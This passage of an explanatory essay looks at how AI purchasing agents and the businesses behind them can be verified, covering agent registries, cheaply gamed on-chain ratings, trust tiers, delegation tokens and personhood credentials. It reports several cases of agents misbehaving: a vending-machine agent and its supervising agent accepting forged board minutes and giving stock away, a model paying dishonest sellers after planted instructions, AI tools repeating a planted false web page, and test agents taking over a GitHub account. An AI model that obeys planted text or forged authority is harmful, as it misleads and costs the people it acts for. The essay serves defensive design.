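Every check in step 3 may be accurate, but the verification company must take its details from the file Barker wrote, and the standard doesn't require it to ask about surveyors, or even about Barker. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later version of the registry proposal, acknowledges that registration can't guarantee an agent's advertised capabilities. Cronian and Johnson warn that passing the checks doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and suggest using several independent providers when a lot is at stake. Two providers could catch each other's mistakes about the website, but both would still take their details from Barker's file.

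Averaging can also hide a serious risk. An agent that scores 5 on four checks and 100 on the fifth, perhaps because its wallet belongs to a known criminal, averages 24, which counts as only "Moderate" risk. The detailed results are available only to the holder of the agent's wallet, so the purchasing agent might never see the 100. The standard's sample code also produces 24, because it returns a fixed passing score for each check without examining anything. The code is meant to show programmers the structure, and a real provider would have to replace those parts.

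### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

ERC-8004's ratings are supposed to cover what the technical checks leave out. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on Ethereum and two related blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file listing at least one service (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). The registry for independent checks wasn't running on any of the three blockchains, so a provider would have had to publish Barker's 10 somewhere else.

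An agent's owner can't rate it from their own account, but they can open another one. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On the Base blockchain, raising an agent's average rating above 90 cost a median of $0.0027, about 1/259 of the median amount that agents there had received in payments.

The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. Some users entered an agent's revenue in dollars, which the standard allows, so a plain average can mix dollars with scores out of 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

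The researchers looked for people posing as many reviewers by tracing which account first funded each reviewer's wallet. Shared funding linked 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared funder isn't proof of fraud, since a company might fund its users' wallets, but the largest groups also gave repetitive scores and labels to many agents. Removing the flagged ratings would have left 86.8% of rated agents on Base with no usable rating.

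This is circular corroboration on a large scale, although not all of it is self-promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, when an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ones typically lowered its average. Xiong and colleagues suspect that much of the activity is automated seeding of the rating system.

They recommend using a median instead of an average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each person rather than each account. The last seems the most important, because an owner can pay himself from a second wallet, which creates a real transaction and costs him only the fee. An earlier version of ERC-8004 required agents to authorise their reviewers in advance. That would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but it would also have let sellers choose who reviewed them.

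*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) observes that the cost of creating a registry entry limits how much the entry proves. Entries can also be transferred, so a buyer can acquire an agent's number along with the ratings someone else earned.

### Domains, repositories and company officers

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, pays more attention to who operates an agent, but groups very different evidence under the label "Verified". An operator can qualify by proving control of a web domain, much as for an ordinary website certificate, or by having the registration entered in a public log, without a domain. Hood treats these as equally strong. A log makes it hard to alter a record secretly, but a logged record can still be false.

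Oddly, the draft also requires the server to report any tier stated in an agent's identity document, even if the registration record lists a different one. The issuer has to sign the document, which should stop most operators from raising their own tier. A relying party can examine the evidence itself, but the draft also lets it act on the reported tier alone.

Agents would also get a trust score from 0 to 1. Hood leaves the formula to whoever issues the score, as with credit bureaus, and invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to take part. But the New Jersey ring's invented borrowers had good credit records, so a good score might not show that an agent is trustworthy either. For purchases, Hood recommends accepting only scores computed in the last 30 seconds. This prevents someone from reusing an old score, but an issuer could recompute a score every 30 seconds from a domain check it made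 a year ago.

Agent-Risk had indexed 964,488 agents when it launched its badge (*Introducing AgentRisk Trust Badges for AI Agents*, 2026). An owner claims an agent's badge by placing a code in the agent's GitHub repository or profile description, which proves control of the account. AISI's test agents had that kind of control when they took over a GitHub account from an earlier run. The score comes from public profiles and records, and the average of authenticity, consistency and transparency makes up 60% of it. If any of those three falls below 2, the total can't exceed 3. This is a better rule than ERC-8126's plain average because several good results can't cancel out one very bad one.

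The vLEI has the strongest first check in the table. GLEIF, which oversees LEIs, authorises certain companies to issue the credentials. An issuer checks the identities of an organisation's representatives to at least the American IAL2 standard and meets them in a live session. The organisation can then authorise credentials for individuals in specific roles, such as its finance chief. Anyone can follow the signatures back to GLEIF. GLEIF is also among the groups building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval, according to *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026).

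With a chain like this, the paint shop could confirm that a company's finance chief had approved an agent's order. But the company's details come from its LEI record, which may only copy a company register, so Barker could qualify. Business Certificates, which the identity companies Proof and Enigma announced in September 2026, have a similar limit. Enigma continuously compares its business data with government records, so it should notice quickly if Barker's company closes, but not that the company has no surveyors.

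### Whose agent is it?

Many agents log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) objects that the website then can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. The paper recommends explicit delegation, in which the agent's access token (a small signed file that software presents to a website) names both the user and the agent.

The usual login standards suit AI agents poorly. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth, which people use to let one app read another's data, assumes that a person is present to consent and that only one program will act for them. But an agent may hand part of its task to another agent hours after the person consents.

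*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two tokens to the one that already identifies the user. Suppose Ruth Ellison, the pension applicant from earlier, wants an agent to buy paint for her. One token identifies Ruth, a second describes the agent, and a third, which Ruth signs, links the two and sets a spending limit and an expiry date. The shop checks all three before it accepts the order.

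This would answer the question about permission very well. How well it identifies Ruth depends on the login behind her own token, which South and colleagues allow to be an ordinary email account. In that case, the shop knows that whoever controls the email address approved the purchase. That is probably enough for paint Ruth has already paid for, but not for a loan.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require the relying party to check every link in the delegation chain when several agents are involved, and would forbid any agent from passing on more permission than it had. *AI Identity* reports that, as of April 2026, no widely deployed token carried a delegation chain that a relying party could verify cryptographically.

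NIST's work on AI agents was also at an early stage, and its identity-proofing standard covers only people. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, and asked for comments by 2 April. The paper proposed a project to show how existing standards such as OAuth could apply to agents. It didn't set levels of assurance that a shop could ask an agent to meet.

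### Proving only that someone is a person

A shop needs to know who is paying, but a discussion forum may only need to know that 500 accounts don't belong to one person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential for this. It has two requirements:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential.
- The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link them through the credential, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

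A zero-knowledge proof lets the holder show that she has a valid credential without revealing which one. The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break the best cryptography. Issuers would have to keep checking that the second assumption holds.

The offline check could require people to visit an office or hold a passport. GAO's investigator had four passports, so an issuer that looked only at passports might have given him four credentials. That would be a small failure by this proposal's standards, because the aim is to stop people from getting thousands. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no government or company controls the whole system. If there were five, and each credential allowed one account, somebody who wanted 1,000 accounts would need the credentials of at least 200 people, though fraudsters would still look for the most careless issuer.

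People can let AI agents use their personhood credentials, so a credential doesn't show that a person is typing. Adler and colleagues suggest that a website could use this to admit agents backed by a person's credential, and suspend the credential if an agent misbehaves. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a later design based on state-issued digital identity, also accepts that people will hand their access to programs. It limits how many identities each person can have on a site in a given period, so a program gets no more than its owner would, though people could still rent out their identities.

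Civil liberties groups worry about tracking. The EFF, an American digital rights organisation, objects that digital identity specifications often recommend privacy protections without requiring them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* describes a petition against identity systems with a hidden ability to track people.

A personhood credential system must, by definition, prevent anyone from linking a holder's pseudonyms through the credential. But users can't easily confirm that the issuer built what it promised, so Adler and colleagues also suggest audits and publishing some of the software. South and colleagues' proposal is more open to tracking, because a login provider such as Google could see every service that Ruth's agent visits. Giving her a separate pseudonym at each service would help, as would credentials that a shop can check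 without contacting the provider, but both make the system more complicated.

Exclusion is a harder objection to answer. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification. *Clear Human Web* admits that a state could cut a person off by revoking their digital identity. Body scans don't solve this either, because some people have no iris to scan, as *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out.

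Adler and colleagues would prefer the credentials to be optional, with a choice of issuers. But they also explain why people may soon feel pressure to use them. Once most trustworthy people attach a credential to their agents, others will assume that an agent without one is suspicious. People who post without a credential would presumably come under the same suspicion.

### Agents that believe what they read

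The harbour manager's purchasing agent has to decide how much to trust a risk score of 10. Unlike the trading programs that may have bought Avon's shares, it can read Barker's documents and judge whether they are plausible. Tests suggest that agents often believe what they read too readily.

In late 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with staff, and a second agent acted as its chief executive. A reporter sent the first agent a forged document describing the business as a public benefit corporation created partly for the staff's fun. She also sent forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's authority and stopped all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free.

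The chief executive agent was supposed to be a safeguard, but it judged the same papers as the first agent and had no other source of information. A message to Andon Labs would have exposed the forgery. The reporters were trying to break the machine, so the episode can't show how often an agent would accept forged papers in ordinary business, and newer models may well do better.

Microsoft researchers ran a more controlled test that year, called Magentic Marketplace. Agents acting for customers chose between simulated businesses, some of which used invented awards, false claims of popularity or instructions planted in their text. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics. GPT-4o sent its payments to the dishonest businesses when they used planted instructions, and two smaller open models were also swayed by invented credentials. These models are old now, but the differences between them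 matter because a fraud can succeed even if it fools only some customers' agents.

Planted web pages can also fool AI tools. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, though Claude wasn't fooled. The false claim was easy to plant because hardly anyone else had written about the subject and no page contradicted his. An invented company has the same advantage, since its owner may have written every page about it.

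*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) offers a partial explanation. The researchers gave models web pages that disagreed about a question, then altered the pages to see what made them more persuasive. Relevance to the question, which anyone planting a page can control, mattered a great deal, while scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference.

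### How an agent could check the root

An agent does have one advantage over a busy harbour manager, which is that its time is cheap. It could afford to trace a claim for every purchase, not just the expensive ones. For Barker's surveys, it might work like this:

1. Write down the claim that matters, which is that Barker's firm employs a qualified surveyor.
2. For each credential, find out what its issuer checked. The risk score and the company number drop out here, because neither issuer asked about surveyors.
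3. Find out where each remaining source got its information, and count sources with the same origin once.
4. Ask somebody who would know, using contact details that didn't come from Barker. A surveyors' professional body would do, or a shipowner he claims to have worked for.
5. If nobody independent can confirm the claim, tell the harbour manager and don't sign.

The agent needs to take the same care with its notes. If it rewrites "Barker's website claims three surveyors" as "employs three surveyors", it could repeat Mythos 5's mistake with its "personas".

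An agent can be persuaded to skip these steps, so ordinary software should enforce the last one. South and colleagues argue that plain-language instructions are too ambiguous to be an agent's only limits and should be backed by fixed permissions. The harbour's payment system could withhold payment until a named employee had approved the contract. The vending machine's software could likewise have required approval from Andon Labs before setting prices to zero, however convincing the board minutes were. Fixed rules do block some honest requests, and people who have to approve too many things stop reading them, as South and colleagues acknowledge.

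Contacting the issuer about every claim would also allow the tracking that the "No Phone Home" petitioners want to prevent. A signed credential that described the first check would let the agent examine that check without contacting the issuer, provided the agent could also consult a published list of withdrawn credentials.

When no such credential exists, as with Barker's claim, the agent has to ask a person. If thousands of purchasing agents phone the same professional body every day, that body will probably use its own agent to answer the calls, and the callers will then need to find out what that agent checks.
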